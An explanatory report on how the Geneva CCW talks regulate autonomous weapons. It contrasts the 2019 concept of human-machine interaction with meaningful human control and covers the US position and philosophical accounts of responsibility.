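# Human-machine interaction as a regulatory concept for autonomous weapons, and how it differs from meaningful human control

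## Autonomous weapons, the Geneva talks and the law of attack

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening. States have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that bans or restricts particular kinds of arms. Since 2017, the convention's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has carried out this work. Much of the debate concerns what a commander or operator must still know, decide and be able to stop when a machine picks the target.

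Two terms have shaped the Geneva talks. "Human-machine interaction", which the convention's parties adopted in 2019, covers any relation between people and a weapon system, from design to use, and is neutral about how close that relation is. "Meaningful human control" requires people to understand and influence a use of force enough to direct it and answer for it. States have never agreed on the second term.

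### What makes a weapon autonomous

Diplomats and lawyers define an autonomous weapon by the critical functions it performs without human help, which are selecting a target and applying force to it. Recent drafts add identifying the target. Identifying means recognising that something on the sensors belongs to a class, such as tanks. Selecting means choosing that particular object for attack, and engaging means applying force to it. Autonomy in other functions does not count. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), excludes weapons that only navigate by themselves or lock on to a target that a person has already defined.

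The definition doesn't require artificial intelligence either. Autonomy can come from a fixed sequence of instructions, according to *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, an explainer from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). The ICRC counts mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons because a person lays the mine, and whoever or whatever comes along later sets it off.

No single definition of autonomous weapons binds all states, but the main ones are similar. The Congressional Research Service (2025), which prepares briefings for the US Congress, cites two. The US Department of Defense refers to weapons that can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", while the GGE provisionally settled in November 2024 on systems that "identify and/or select, and engage a target". A year later, the *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on LAWS (lethal autonomous weapon systems,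 the UN's term) dropped the "and/or" and required a system to be able to identify, select and engage a target. Read literally, that narrows the class. Under the same draft, a weapon still counts if an operator has set the parameters of its targets, or if it destroys objects without killing anyone.

All these weapons work by applying set parameters. The machine compares sensor readings with a target profile. *Target profiles* (2020), a paper from the British arms-control organisation Article 36, defines this as the set of conditions under which the system will apply force. A profile may consist of a vehicle's shape, heat or radar signature, speed and direction.

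The crew of a remotely piloted drone watches a video feed, sees an air-defence radar beside a road, decides to attack it and releases a missile. The drone may hold its course and land by itself, but the crew has chosen the target, the place and the moment of attack. The crew of a loitering munition, a flying bomb that circles while it searches for something to hit, enters a search area, a time limit and the signature of a type of radar, then launches it. The munition dives when its sensors register a match, which may be forty minutes later.

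The second crew also made a decision, but it was to let the munition strike any radar of this type in this area during this hour, not to strike this particular radar. According to the ICRC, the user of such a weapon cannot determine in advance who or what it will hit, or exactly when or where. The human decision comes earlier and covers a class of targets. If an ambulance pulls up next to the radar after launch, the crew has already made its decision.

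The same weapon can be semi-autonomous or autonomous depending on how an operator uses it. The United States (2020) gave the example of a missile that can select and engage enemy tanks. The US military classes the missile as semi-autonomous if the operator identifies one tank and fires at it, but as autonomous if the operator sends the missile to loiter over an area and find a tank.

The GGE was still working on this point in the last hours of its 2026 session. The chair, Dutch diplomat Robert in den Bosch, recorded the understanding that the group's definition depends on what a system "is capable of", regardless of its designers' purpose. An exception applies when the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined a specific target or group of targets. According to the automatic United Nations transcript of 4 September, he added that a category within which the machine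 picks the objects does not qualify. Norway had given examples three days earlier, in the debate transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). One enemy vehicle with a known licence plate or one convoy of tanks moving down a particular road would come under the exception, but enemy vehicles in general would not.

Some delegations wanted the exception to apply only where the attackers had also set the time of engagement. China objected that armies have used passively triggered weapons since the First World War, and that the addition would bring in many weapons it regards as non-autonomous. The ICRC already classes some of those weapons, such as mines, as autonomous.

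### In, on and out of the loop

Writers often sort weapons by the operator's place in a "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and attacking. With a person in the loop, the weapon waits for someone's approval before each attack, as a piloted drone does. With a person on the loop, it attacks by itself while someone watches and can stop it. An example is a ship's close-in defence gun, which shoots down incoming missiles under a sailor's supervision. With the person out of the loop, the weapon attacks and nobody can intervene, as with a buried mine.

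A weapon with a person on the loop is still an autonomous weapon. The United States expressly includes operator-supervised systems in its definition of autonomous weapons. The ICRC reports that, apart from mines, almost all autonomous weapons now in use are supervised by human operators who can intervene in real time.

These labels describe the operator's position but not the quality of the operator's involvement. An officer who approves forty strikes an hour from a software-generated list, with no other information about any of them, is as fully in the loop as a colleague who has watched a single building for a week. A supervisor with a stop button and two seconds to press it is on the loop. A crew that releases a munition for ten minutes over a stretch of sea that holds only enemy warships is out of the loop, but may have a better idea of what it will hit than the officer with the list.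 Software can also guide a person who does all the firing. UNODA, for example, describes computer vision that only draws a human operator's attention to notable objects in view.

The International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons, a research panel with funding from the German foreign office, offered a more useful test at a Geneva event in April 2018. Digital Watch's *The human role in LAWS* (2018) reports that the panel's Marcel Dickow called for operators to understand both the state of the weapon and its surroundings, and to be able to step in and take back control. Both requirements depend partly on the machine's design, including its interface, and partly on the procedures for using it. The loop labels indicate whether an operator can step in, but not whether the operator understands the situation.

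Dickow's colleague Anja Dahlmann described the low end of the scale as "boxed autonomy". People gather the information and set all the safeguards in advance, and the machine then works within those limits without anyone following events as they happen. The panel also held that autonomy is a property of functions and that calling a whole system autonomous is confusing, since a weapon may steer itself but still need permission to fire.

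### The Geneva talks and the consensus rule

The CCW deals with weapons that cause unnecessary suffering to combatants or strike civilians indiscriminately. Its rules on particular weapons are in separate protocols. The Swiss Mission in Geneva's *Disarmament and non-proliferation* lists five, including one on mines and booby traps and one on blinding lasers. Most states that want a treaty on autonomous weapons have another such protocol in mind.

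The parties created the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) at their review conference in 2016. Despite its name, the group is an open diplomatic meeting. Any of the 128 parties may take part, and states outside the convention, international organisations and campaign groups may attend. It met for ten days a year from 2024 to 2026. The group drafts texts and makes recommendations, and the parties decide what to do with them at their own conferences.

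Both bodies work by consensus, so a single state can block a text, however many others are in favour. In 2021 the group could not agree on any account of its own discussions, and Switzerland (2021), in a joint statement with Norway, South Africa, Sweden and others, said it was deeply disappointed. By August 2026 the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 of the 128 parties as ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's text, a bare majority that might have been enough if decisions were made by vote. At the review conference in November, opposition from the United States, Russia and other states prevented a mandate for treaty negotiations, as JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported.

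Under the consensus rule, a chair who expects an objection will often remove the wording before anyone openly vetoes it. In den Bosch, who chaired the talks, did this on 3 September 2026, when he dropped a paragraph that dealt with the manufacture of these weapons, among other matters. Some delegations could not accept "shall", which they read as treaty language, and he feared that "should" would water down obligations that states already have. He reminded the room that "we are 128" and that the report could contain only what all of them could accept, according to the United Nations transcript of that day. The following week, Austria complained that a few delegations had forced deletions and sometimes fundamental changes at the last minute, according to the discussion transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

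States can also join a consensus on a text while reading it differently. Türkiye announced on 4 September that it was ready to join the consensus, on the recorded understanding that the report's references to control and human judgement set no legal standard beyond existing law. States can therefore accept a phrase because each is free to interpret it in its own way.

Some defend the consensus rule because it keeps the states that build the weapons in the talks. A treaty that the main military powers didn't join would not limit their arsenals. Russia calls the CCW the best possible platform for the subject and considers discussion elsewhere counterproductive.

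The talks have gone through five stages, which Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* follows up to 2025:

- 2014 to 2016: the parties hold three informal meetings of experts.
- 2017: the GGE meets for the first time.
- 2019: the parties adopt eleven guiding principles, one of them on human-machine interaction.
- 2024: the chair introduces the "rolling text", a running draft of elements for an international instrument.
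- 2026: the GGE adopts its report in September, and in November the parties give it two more years to draft an instrument, binding or not.

### Three rules on attack

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs conduct in armed conflict, and states on all sides of the Geneva debate accept that it applies to autonomous weapons. Russia argues that IHL already covers these weapons and sees no convincing case for further restrictions, while a majority of the governments at the November conference held that IHL was not written with automated targeting in mind. Three IHL rules come up constantly in the debate.

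The principle of distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only the former. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carried soldiers for a while but regained its protection because it returned to purely civilian use before the strike.

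Proportionality applies even when the target is lawful. Attackers must not attack if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage. Bringing down a full apartment block to destroy one parked army lorry would break the rule.

Precautions are the steps that planners and commanders must take, as far as feasible, to check the target, spare civilians and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. A commander who can destroy a bridge just as well at night, when nobody is crossing, should not do it at rush hour.

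In each example the answer depends on facts at the time of the strike, which can change. The drone crew can look again before it fires, but the loitering munition's crew has to judge at launch, for every strike the weapon might carry out in that area and period. The ICRC considers such a judgement possible only under strict limits on the weapon and where it operates. The difficulty is small in most present uses because armed forces typically aim autonomous weapons at missiles, radars and warships in places without civilians, but the ICRC sees these constraints loosening.

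States disagree about what this means for the people involved. Russia accepts that human control matters and wants each state to choose its form. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* describes a 2025 consultation at which in den Bosch asked delegations whether the law always requires direct control or oversight while the weapon selects and engages targets, or whether people can sometimes exercise their judgement beforehand. Every formula in the Geneva texts is an attempt to answer the broader question of what people must do, and when, for a use of such a weapon to be acceptable.

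## What "human-machine interaction" means in the 2019 guiding principles

The GGE's 2018 agenda used the phrase "human-machine interaction" in an item on the human element in the use of lethal force, but did not define it. The phrase went from there into the 2019 guiding principles, partly because many delegations had come to think about a weapon's whole life cycle, and partly because the United States would not accept "human control".

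### From the touch points to an eleventh principle

In April 2018 the group's chair, the Indian diplomat Amandeep Singh Gill, showed delegations a diagram known as the "sunrise slide". It marked four "touch points" at which people act on a weapon during its life: research and development; testing and legal review; deployment, with command and control; and use, including the power to abort. By August delegations had added political direction before development and assessment after use, and had put training into the deployment stage, according to the Group of Governmental Experts on LAWS's *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018).

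People do different things at these points. Engineers write the software and build in ways for an operator to intervene. Testers and lawyers establish whether forces can use the weapon in compliance with IHL. Commanders set its mission, and operators activate and monitor it. Afterwards, anyone who wants to hold a person accountable may need records of what the system did.

Some delegations preferred this approach to a "silver bullet" such as keeping a human in the loop, because no single touch point could describe everything people do. They also argued that the approach would not dilute responsibility, since somebody is accountable at each touch point.

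One weapon that delegations presented that year was an anti-tank artillery system. A person chooses only the target area. The warhead then releases two submunitions, each of which scans a circle 200 metres across with heat and radar sensors, attacks if it detects a target and destroys itself if it doesn't. Nobody can stop the submunitions after release. By the loop labels, people are then out of the loop, but on Gill's diagram they have acted on the weapon at every stage before release, and the weapon has passed legal reviews in two states.

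Gill also showed a list of the terms delegations were using. It had four verbs (such as "maintaining" and "ensuring"), six qualifiers (such as "meaningful" and "appropriate") and eight nouns (such as "control", "judgment" and "supervision"), which can be combined into 192 phrases. Delegations argued about the eight nouns under the heading of "interaction", which was not one of them.

The group agreed on ten "possible guiding principles" in 2018, none of which mentioned interaction. In 2019 most states still wanted to speak of human control. The United States and Australia objected that people could interpret "control" in contradictory ways, and the Americans preferred "human judgement". Others suggested compromises, including "type and degree of human-machine interaction". Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin give this account in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*,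 a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

The group removed "human control" as a stand-alone phrase from its 2019 report at the insistence of the United States. Brazil and Costa Rica were among those that criticized the decision. "Human-machine interaction" became the overarching concept instead, partly because many delegations kept referring to the stages on Gill's diagram. The group also dropped the word "possible" from the ten principles and recommended an eleventh, which it listed as principle (c).

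### Principle (c), clause by clause

The official text is in an annex to the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties' *Final report* (2019). Under principle (c), human-machine interaction can vary in form and timing, and should ensure that any use of autonomous weapons complies with international law, in particular IHL. The principle also names some factors to consider when determining the "quality and extent" of the interaction.

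The principles are not binding. The group affirmed all eleven "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", and the parties allowed it to develop them further. A state that endorsed principle (c) could still argue for a ban, a treaty or no new rules.

Human-machine interaction "may take various forms". A state that endorses this wording accepts that more than one arrangement is legitimate, so it can't insist that the only legitimate one is for an operator to approve every shot. It doesn't have to accept that any particular form is necessary. A sailor who watches a ship's defence gun and can switch it off is interacting with the weapon, and so is the engineer who decided which objects the gun can recognise. The wording contains no basis for preferring one of these forms to the other.

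Merel Ekelhof, a researcher at the UN disarmament research institute UNIDIR, asked what the interaction covers and who carries it out, two questions that this wording leaves open. She spoke at a February 2020 seminar in Rio de Janeiro, whose proceedings were published as *Rio Seminar on Autonomous Weapons Systems* by FUNAG, a foundation of the Brazilian foreign ministry. The interaction might concern the weapon, its critical functions, each attack or the whole targeting process. The person might be the operator or somebody several levels of command higher. Ekelhof warned that looking only at the operator and the weapon during deployment gives an incomplete picture, because armed forces distribute control among many people.

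Interaction may also "be implemented at various stages of the life cycle of a weapon". A state that accepts this wording accepts that design, testing and training count, and that the operator is not the only person with a role. But "various" is weaker than the wording of principle (b), under which human responsibility is to be considered "across the entire life cycle". Under principle (c), people might act on the weapon at only some stages.

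The clause therefore doesn't settle whether work at one stage can replace work at another, such as whether thorough testing can make up for an operator's inability to intervene. Any state that fields the anti-tank submunitions has in practice accepted that it can, at least for that weapon. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin report that states agreed in 2019 that human-machine interaction can take various forms and occur at various stages, but did not agree on the type and degree of control that each stage requires.

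Article 36's *Critical Commentary on the "Guiding Principles"* (2019) finds a partial answer in the second sentence of principle (c). If the operational context matters, at least some of the interaction should take place when people can consider it. This inference is reasonable, but the parties did not write it down.

The next words are "should ensure". "Ensure" is demanding because it means securing a result, not just trying to. "Should" is weaker than the "must" that the parties used in principle (b), where human responsibility "must be retained", and in principle (d), where accountability "must be ensured". The subject of the sentence is the interaction itself, so it does not assign a task to any government, manufacturer or commander.

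A state does concede that the purpose of human-machine interaction is to keep the use of the weapon lawful. An arrangement that leads to unlawful attacks has therefore failed, however many people took part in it. Article 36 considered this link to legal compliance a useful addition to the principles.

The standard in principle (c) is compliance with international law, and states disagree on whether it should go further. Austria, Brazil and Mexico were among those who argued in 2019 that moral considerations should also guide the human role, and that ethics require direct human agency in decisions to use force. The introduction to the guiding principles refers to ethical perspectives, but principle (c) does not. Ekelhof called it controversial whether interaction should serve compliance with existing law or a higher standard. States also disagree about how much of a human role existing law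 requires.

The second sentence of principle (c) deals with the "quality and extent" of human-machine interaction. In 2018 the group had considered it useful to work towards shared understandings on this. In 2019 it had none to record, and the principle lists factors to consider instead. Under it, a state accepts that the amount and kind of human involvement should fit the situation, and that it should consider the characteristics and capabilities of the system "as a whole". An accurate sensor, for example, would not be enough to justify light supervision if the communication link often fails.

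The principle also leaves open who makes the determination, how to weigh the factors, and how much involvement is enough. Article 36 points out that "operational context" could refer to one specific operation or simply to the fact that forces will use the system at sea. Under the broader reading, a defence ministry could decide on the human role once, when it buys the weapon, whereas the narrower reading would require a commander to decide again before each operation.

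The International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons (iPRAW) gives the example of a weapon that may use the same function to fire at incoming munitions and to strike back at the place they came from. When it fires at munitions, a suitable design and continued supervision after activation could provide the necessary human control. For the counterattack, someone needs to understand the situation at the source of the enemy fire and make a legal judgement before using force. If the "operational context" is defined only as the defence of a base, it covers both cases without distinguishing between them.

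### The American reading

The United States explained what it meant by interaction a year before principle (c) existed, in *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies*, which it submitted to the group on 28 August 2018. It saw the key issue as whether machines help the commanders and operators who use them carry out their intentions. A commander who intends to obey the law and spare civilians needs a weapon that does what the commander wants. Interaction, in this view, is the set of practical steps that make this likely.

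Some of these steps reduce "unintended engagements". The US Department of Defense uses this term for force that harms people or objects that the operators did not intend to target. The term also covers collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. Accidental attacks on civilians or friendly troops are obvious examples. An attack on an authorised target can also be unintended if circumstances have changed since it was authorised, for instance because the two sides have negotiated a ceasefire.

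For this reason the department requires a weapon to complete its attack within the time the commander and operator intended. Otherwise it must break off or get further human input. A loitering munition that a crew sent to look for radars for an hour could not continue into a second hour without that input.

Other steps preserve human judgment, an idea that comes from Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the department first issued in 2012. The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In January 2023, the department replaced the version that the 2018 paper quotes but kept this requirement.

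The word "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. The United States argues that the right level of human judgment can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. Sometimes less human involvement is better. For example, the Phalanx gun, the Aegis naval system and the Patriot air-defence system can hit incoming missiles faster and more accurately than a human gunner could. The paper does not set a minimum level of judgment.

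The United States distinguishes judgment over the use of force from control over the weapon. An operator who presses a button by reflex whenever the system recommends a strike may control every part of the weapon but exercises little or no judgment. Conversely, automating basic tasks can give the operator more time to understand the wider situation. The paper gives the example of a US Air Force system that serves human intentions by taking control away. When an aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system takes over, pulls it clear and hands control back to the pilot.

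People can also make the legal judgment before the strike, so that the machine does not need to assess whether something is a lawful target. Commanders can confine a weapon to an area that is itself a military objective, such as an enemy headquarters complex, much as they would use artillery against it. They can also choose a target profile that only military equipment should match. The United States says openly that the directive reflects a deliberate decision to permit weapons programmed to make targeting "decisions".

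Most of the practical measures come before the weapon reaches an operator:

- Engineers test the system under realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do to it, and look for behaviour that nobody anticipated.
- Armed forces train operators in its capabilities and limits. The paper refers to accidents in which Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft, and concludes from studies of such accidents that better training could prevent similar mistakes.
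- Designers provide an interface that trained operators can readily understand.
- Senior officials review weapons that use autonomy in new ways, once before formal development and again before the forces receive them.

This reading of interaction covers the whole life cycle and fits principle (c) well. The United States' *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) describes legal reviews of new weapons as an opportunity to consider good practices under that principle. The 2018 paper opposes international standards for interaction on the ground that technology would soon make them obsolete. It recommends instead that states exchange their practices and carry out their own reviews.

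The United States also argued against using the word "control" because delegations meant different things by it, control systems vary greatly between weapons, and control is only one means of complying with the law. It denied that autonomy leaves a gap in accountability, arguing that commanders are responsible for their decisions to use force whatever weapon they choose.

Some Americans see little difference between the two vocabularies. Amanda Wall of the US State Department told the Rio seminar that listeners might well think the directive's measures would also be useful for ensuring meaningful human control. Heather Roff, who helped to develop the concept of meaningful human control, goes further in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion*, where she considers it essentially the same as "appropriate human judgment". She compares both with US military doctrine,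 in which "positive control" means assurance that forces carry out authorised missions and "negative control" means preventing unauthorised use. This pair resembles the two halves of the American reading, carrying out intentions and avoiding unintended engagements.

Brazil disagreed in an August 2020 working paper, reprinted by FUNAG, describing judgment and intent as subjective and control as objective. Brazil used "control" to refer to the interface and the weapon's modes of operation, from "off" through "manual" to "auto". It suggested requiring a supervisor to enter a password before a weapon could go from semi-automatic to fully autonomous operation, so that somebody would be accountable if the result was not what the user intended.

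An investigator can establish who entered a password much more easily than what a commander had in mind. But entering a password is no better evidence of what the supervisor was thinking than pressing a button by reflex.

Another difficulty with the American test is that it depends on how specific the commander's intention was. A commander who sends a loitering munition after any radar of one type in a wide area intends many possible strikes, including some at places the commander knows nothing about. The definition sets a limit, because it always counts civilian harm beyond what the law allows as unintended. Within that limit, a commander can reduce the number of unintended engagements just by intending something broader.

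### Three senses of one term

Speakers in the debate use "human-machine interaction" in at least three senses, often without noticing the change.

"Human-machine interaction" can describe any human contact with a weapon system. Gill's diagram is based on this sense and includes even a government's political direction before development as a point of contact. Every weapon, even a buried mine, involves interaction in this sense, so a promise to maintain it places no limit on a state.

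The term can also be a broad one that includes human control. The group used it this way in its 2019 report, where it raised the question of which elements of control and judgement belong to human-machine interaction. Brazil wanted "human-machine interaction, including human control" to be the cornerstone of the talks. It placed judgement and control at different levels of the interaction, with judgement concerning the doctrine for employing a weapon and control concerning its operation. States that prefer different words can all accept the broad term, but they still have to decide which of the elements it covers they require.

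In the third sense, interaction is one means of control among several, and people exercise it while the weapon is in use. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a UNIDIR report, lists three such means, following an earlier study by SIPRI and the ICRC:

- control over the weapon's parameters, such as the types of target it may attack;
- control over the environment, such as limits on where forces may use it;
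- control through human-machine interaction during use, such as supervision by an operator.

Suppose a navy programs a munition to attack only warships, releases it over an area of sea without civilian traffic, and has an operator who watches it and can call off the attack. Under this classification, only the operator's part is human-machine interaction, while Gill's diagram also includes the limit on targets and the choice of location.

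The umbrella and the list of means also contradict each other, because the umbrella makes control a part of interaction while the list makes interaction a part of control. Brazil's paper treats control as a form of interaction, then a page later adopts the SIPRI and ICRC list, in which control includes interaction. Puscas quotes principle (c), under which interaction can take place at various stages of a weapon's life cycle, shortly before a list that confines interaction to the weapon's use. The abbreviation "HMI" adds to the confusion because it commonly stands for both "human-machine interaction" and "human-machine interface".

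A sentence from the 2018 report shows what is at stake. The Group of Governmental Experts on LAWS noted that it would be useful to keep working towards "shared understandings on the extent and quality of the human-machine interaction" in the phases of a weapon's life cycle. The task differs with each sense:

- If interaction is any human contact, states have to describe who does what in each phase. Each could hand in a chart of its engineers, testers, trainers and operators, and nobody would have to meet a minimum.
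- If interaction is the umbrella, states have to settle how much control, judgement or supervision each phase needs. That was the question on which they could not agree in 2019.
- If interaction is one means of control during use, states have to discuss how operators supervise a weapon and intervene. Limits on targets and areas are then a separate subject, and the reference to several phases makes little sense, because this kind of interaction exists only in one.

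What principle (c) requires also depends on which sense of "interaction" is used. If interaction means only supervision during use, the operator's supervision alone would have to ensure that every attack was lawful, and the anti-tank submunitions would not comply because nobody can intervene after their release. They may comply if interaction includes the design, the legal review and the choice of the target area.

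## What meaningful human control requires

The phrase "meaningful human control" is older than the guiding principles. The organisation Article 36 coined it as "meaningful human control over individual attacks". In *Filling the Empty Box*, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) credit Article 36's papers, the earliest from 2013, with putting the idea at the centre of the debate. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) disputes that the concept has a single originator. That is fair with respect to the concept's content, which many people have added to.

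Article 36's managing partner, Richard Moyes, explained the reasoning in a paper for the CCW's meeting of experts in April 2016. The weapons under discussion were diverse and often hypothetical, which made autonomy hard to define. Moyes started from what people must do, so that delegations could ask whether a given technology still allowed it. He proposed defining lethal autonomous weapons as systems with elements of autonomy that operate "without the necessary forms of human control". A ship's defence gun would fall outside that definition if its crew exercised the necessary control, regardless of what its software could do.

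The requirement for meaningful human control rests on two premises. The first is that people broadly consider it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates a target, without understanding the situation, does not substantially control the use of force. Human control is therefore necessary and must be substantial, which is what "meaningful" expresses. Moyes deliberately left open how much control that is.

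### Four elements of control

Moyes's paper lists four elements, which cover the people and procedures around a weapon as well as the machine.

The technology should be predictable, so that users know how it will respond; reliable, so that it rarely fails and does no unwanted harm when it does; and transparent, so that users can understand how it works. A munition whose software kept learning in the field, without limits on what it could learn, would not meet this standard, because the version that struck a target would not be the one engineers had tested.

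The people who plan an attack need accurate information about the result they want, the weapon and the place where it will operate. They have to know which objects will match the target profile and whether the warhead has a wide or narrow blast. Moyes concludes from this that, in equally complex environments, people have less control over a weapon that operates independently over a larger area or for a longer time. A large area of sea may still be easier to understand than a small area on land. If a crew sent a loitering munition over a province for six hours without recent pictures of the area, they would lack the information they need, even if the munition had an excellent radar seeker.

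Human judgement and action must also be timely, because information about a place goes out of date. Someone has to judge the situation and choose to activate the weapon, and if it will operate for long, someone may need to be able to stop it. An antipersonnel mine does not meet this requirement, since it may explode years after a soldier buried it. Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) notes that the Mine Ban Treaty prohibits mines that a person's presence sets off, but not those that a soldier detonates by remote control after assessing the situation.

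The fourth element is accountability, which should extend beyond the commander to the people who produce and maintain the technology and those who supply the information. Suppose a contractor updates a drone's target profiles remotely and keeps no record of the versions. If the drone then struck a school bus, investigators could not establish whether the commander, the contractor or the intelligence staff had made the mistake.

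The elements are considered together, so a weapon that is weak on one does not necessarily fail overall. Nobody can call back the anti-tank submunitions described earlier, but a commander with good information about the small circle they search might still have enough control. Human Rights Watch groups similar elements into decision-making, technological and operational components, and holds that no component is sufficient by itself. The operational components include limits on target types, area and duration.

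### The objection that "meaningful" means nothing in particular

Critics have complained from the start that "meaningful" is vague. Moyes replied that "appropriate", "effective" and "sufficient" are just as vague until someone specifies what control is required. He preferred "meaningful" because it is general, whereas "appropriate" depends on context, and because it suggests human meaning rather than something administrative or technical.

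This answers those who want a different adjective, but it does not specify what control requires. Moyes acknowledged that his elements do not establish how much information or time is enough. Three years later, Amoroso and Tamburrini still called the requirement "little more than an empty box", though they thought its ambiguity could help bridge differences between states.

A recent attempt to put numbers on the concept shows how much is still unsettled. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) scores human control on five dimensions, with these illustrative weights:

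- how well the deploying state understands the system: 0.25
- how well it can predict the system's actions: 0.25
- whether it can override them in real time: 0.30
- whether it has time to intervene: 0.10
- whether it can audit decisions afterwards: 0.10

The paper found no published research that asked people how they would weight these dimensions. With a simple weighted sum, a weapon that nobody could override would still score 0.70 out of 1 if it scored perfectly on every other dimension. People who consider an override indispensable would need a minimum score for that dimension, which no weighting can provide.

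### Why the unit is an individual attack

Article 36's full phrase also specifies that people must control each individual attack. "Attack" is an IHL term. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions addresses its rules on precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and Moyes takes this to mean people. For each attack, they must judge the target, the expected civilian harm and the military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

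One attack can include many explosions. Moyes accepts that a commander who orders the destruction of twelve armoured vehicles on a known stretch of road can make one judgement about all of them. He worries that autonomy will expand what counts as one attack. If the twelve vehicles are scattered across a district and the munitions have two days to find them, the commander knows much less about what is next to each vehicle. If this still counts as one attack, a single judgement at the start is enough. If an attack could cover a province and last a month, a commander could approve a whole campaign on its expected overall result, even though some of its strikes would be unlawful if judged separately.

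Moyes concluded that a machine must not go from one attack to the next without a new human judgement. He also disagreed with states that consider national weapons reviews sufficient. Reviewers test a weapon against the rules on attacks, and that test becomes easier to pass if autonomous weapons gradually broaden what counts as an attack. He conceded that the law does not define exactly where one attack ends, so he wanted states to work on that question.

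Other supporters of the concept don't define it in terms of individual attacks. Human Rights Watch wants control over "the use of force", which also covers policing and algorithms used earlier in targeting. In August 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed negotiating a treaty to ensure meaningful human control "over critical functions". A government could read "critical functions" as a requirement about how a type of weapon is designed, and consider it met before any particular attack. That reading is much harder if the requirement refers to individual attacks.

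### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, took their theory from the philosophy of free will. The philosophers Fischer and Ravizza argue that people are responsible for an action if the mechanism that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with agoraphobia may see every reason to help a person in the street and still be unable to go outside, so the mechanism does not respond to reasons. A brainwashed person's mechanism may respond to reasons, but those reasons are somebody else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon and the people around it as one extended decision-making mechanism, and adapt both conditions to it.

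Their "tracking" condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts that matter to those reasons. They test this by considering how the system would respond if the facts were different, an approach they adapt from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. For example, the system would have to register whether there were children at the target and change its behaviour as the humans' reasons require.

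Correct results alone do not satisfy this condition. In one experiment, software that seemed to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies without mistakes had learned to look for snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. A weapon could likewise pass its trials by detecting something that happened to appear alongside enemy tanks in the training images.

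The reasons can belong to designers, programmers or legislators as well as the operator. People can also meet the condition by changing the surroundings, as when a city gives self-driving cars a separate lane because they cannot cope with cyclists. By the same logic, a munition that cannot recognise an ambulance might track its commander's reasons over the open sea but not in a town.

The second condition, "tracing", requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what its effects may be. That person must also be in a position to understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. They can be in this position well before the event. A drunk driver, for example, may be incapable of responsible action at the moment of a crash, but is still responsible for it because they decided earlier to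 drink.

Tracing can fail even if everyone acts in good faith. The programmers may know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders may accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they have had too little training. Each group then meets only half of the condition. The result is a responsibility gap, which Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, defines as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible.

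Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the theory to a dispute between Asaro and Roorda. Asaro holds that an operator must make a decision close to the time of each attack. Roorda thinks it is enough for commanders to follow a proper targeting procedure such as NATO's, because they will then use the weapon only where it behaves as they intend. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that people can control something from a distance, but they doubt that a procedure ensures commanders have the necessary understanding. A general would have to assess, among other things, whether the weapon can comply with the law in that particular place, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and whether staff could deactivate it at once. In 2018 they concluded that robots of the time would not be under meaningful human control if they could start attacks unsupervised on a changing battlefield,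 but that future robots might be if their use was suitably restricted.

The theory is better at identifying who is responsible than at protecting civilians. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack meets both conditions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this because they regard control as necessary but not sufficient for moral conduct, but it is harder to reconcile with their requirement that the system respond to relevant *moral* reasons. Tracing is also difficult to verify from outside because it depends on what a particular person understood. An inspector could look at training records, but they are indirect evidence of that understanding.

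### "Autonomous control is human control"

If designers' reasons count, human involvement after launch may seem unnecessary. A post on the ICRC's law and policy blog, which does not represent the organisation's positions, makes this case under the heading "Autonomous control is human control". On this view, people write the software that determines when a weapon attacks, so an army that uses an autonomous weapon is choosing between a live human decision and a decision process that humans defined earlier, and the machine does not take control from people in either case.

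On this view, meaningful control consists of whatever human or technical measures keep an operation within the commander's intent and the law. Some operations will need an operator in the loop and others will not. The post's author acknowledges other arguments for human involvement, such as the dignity of the people under attack, but thinks anyone persuaded by them should ask for a separate rule setting a minimum level of involvement, rather than present it as a matter of control.

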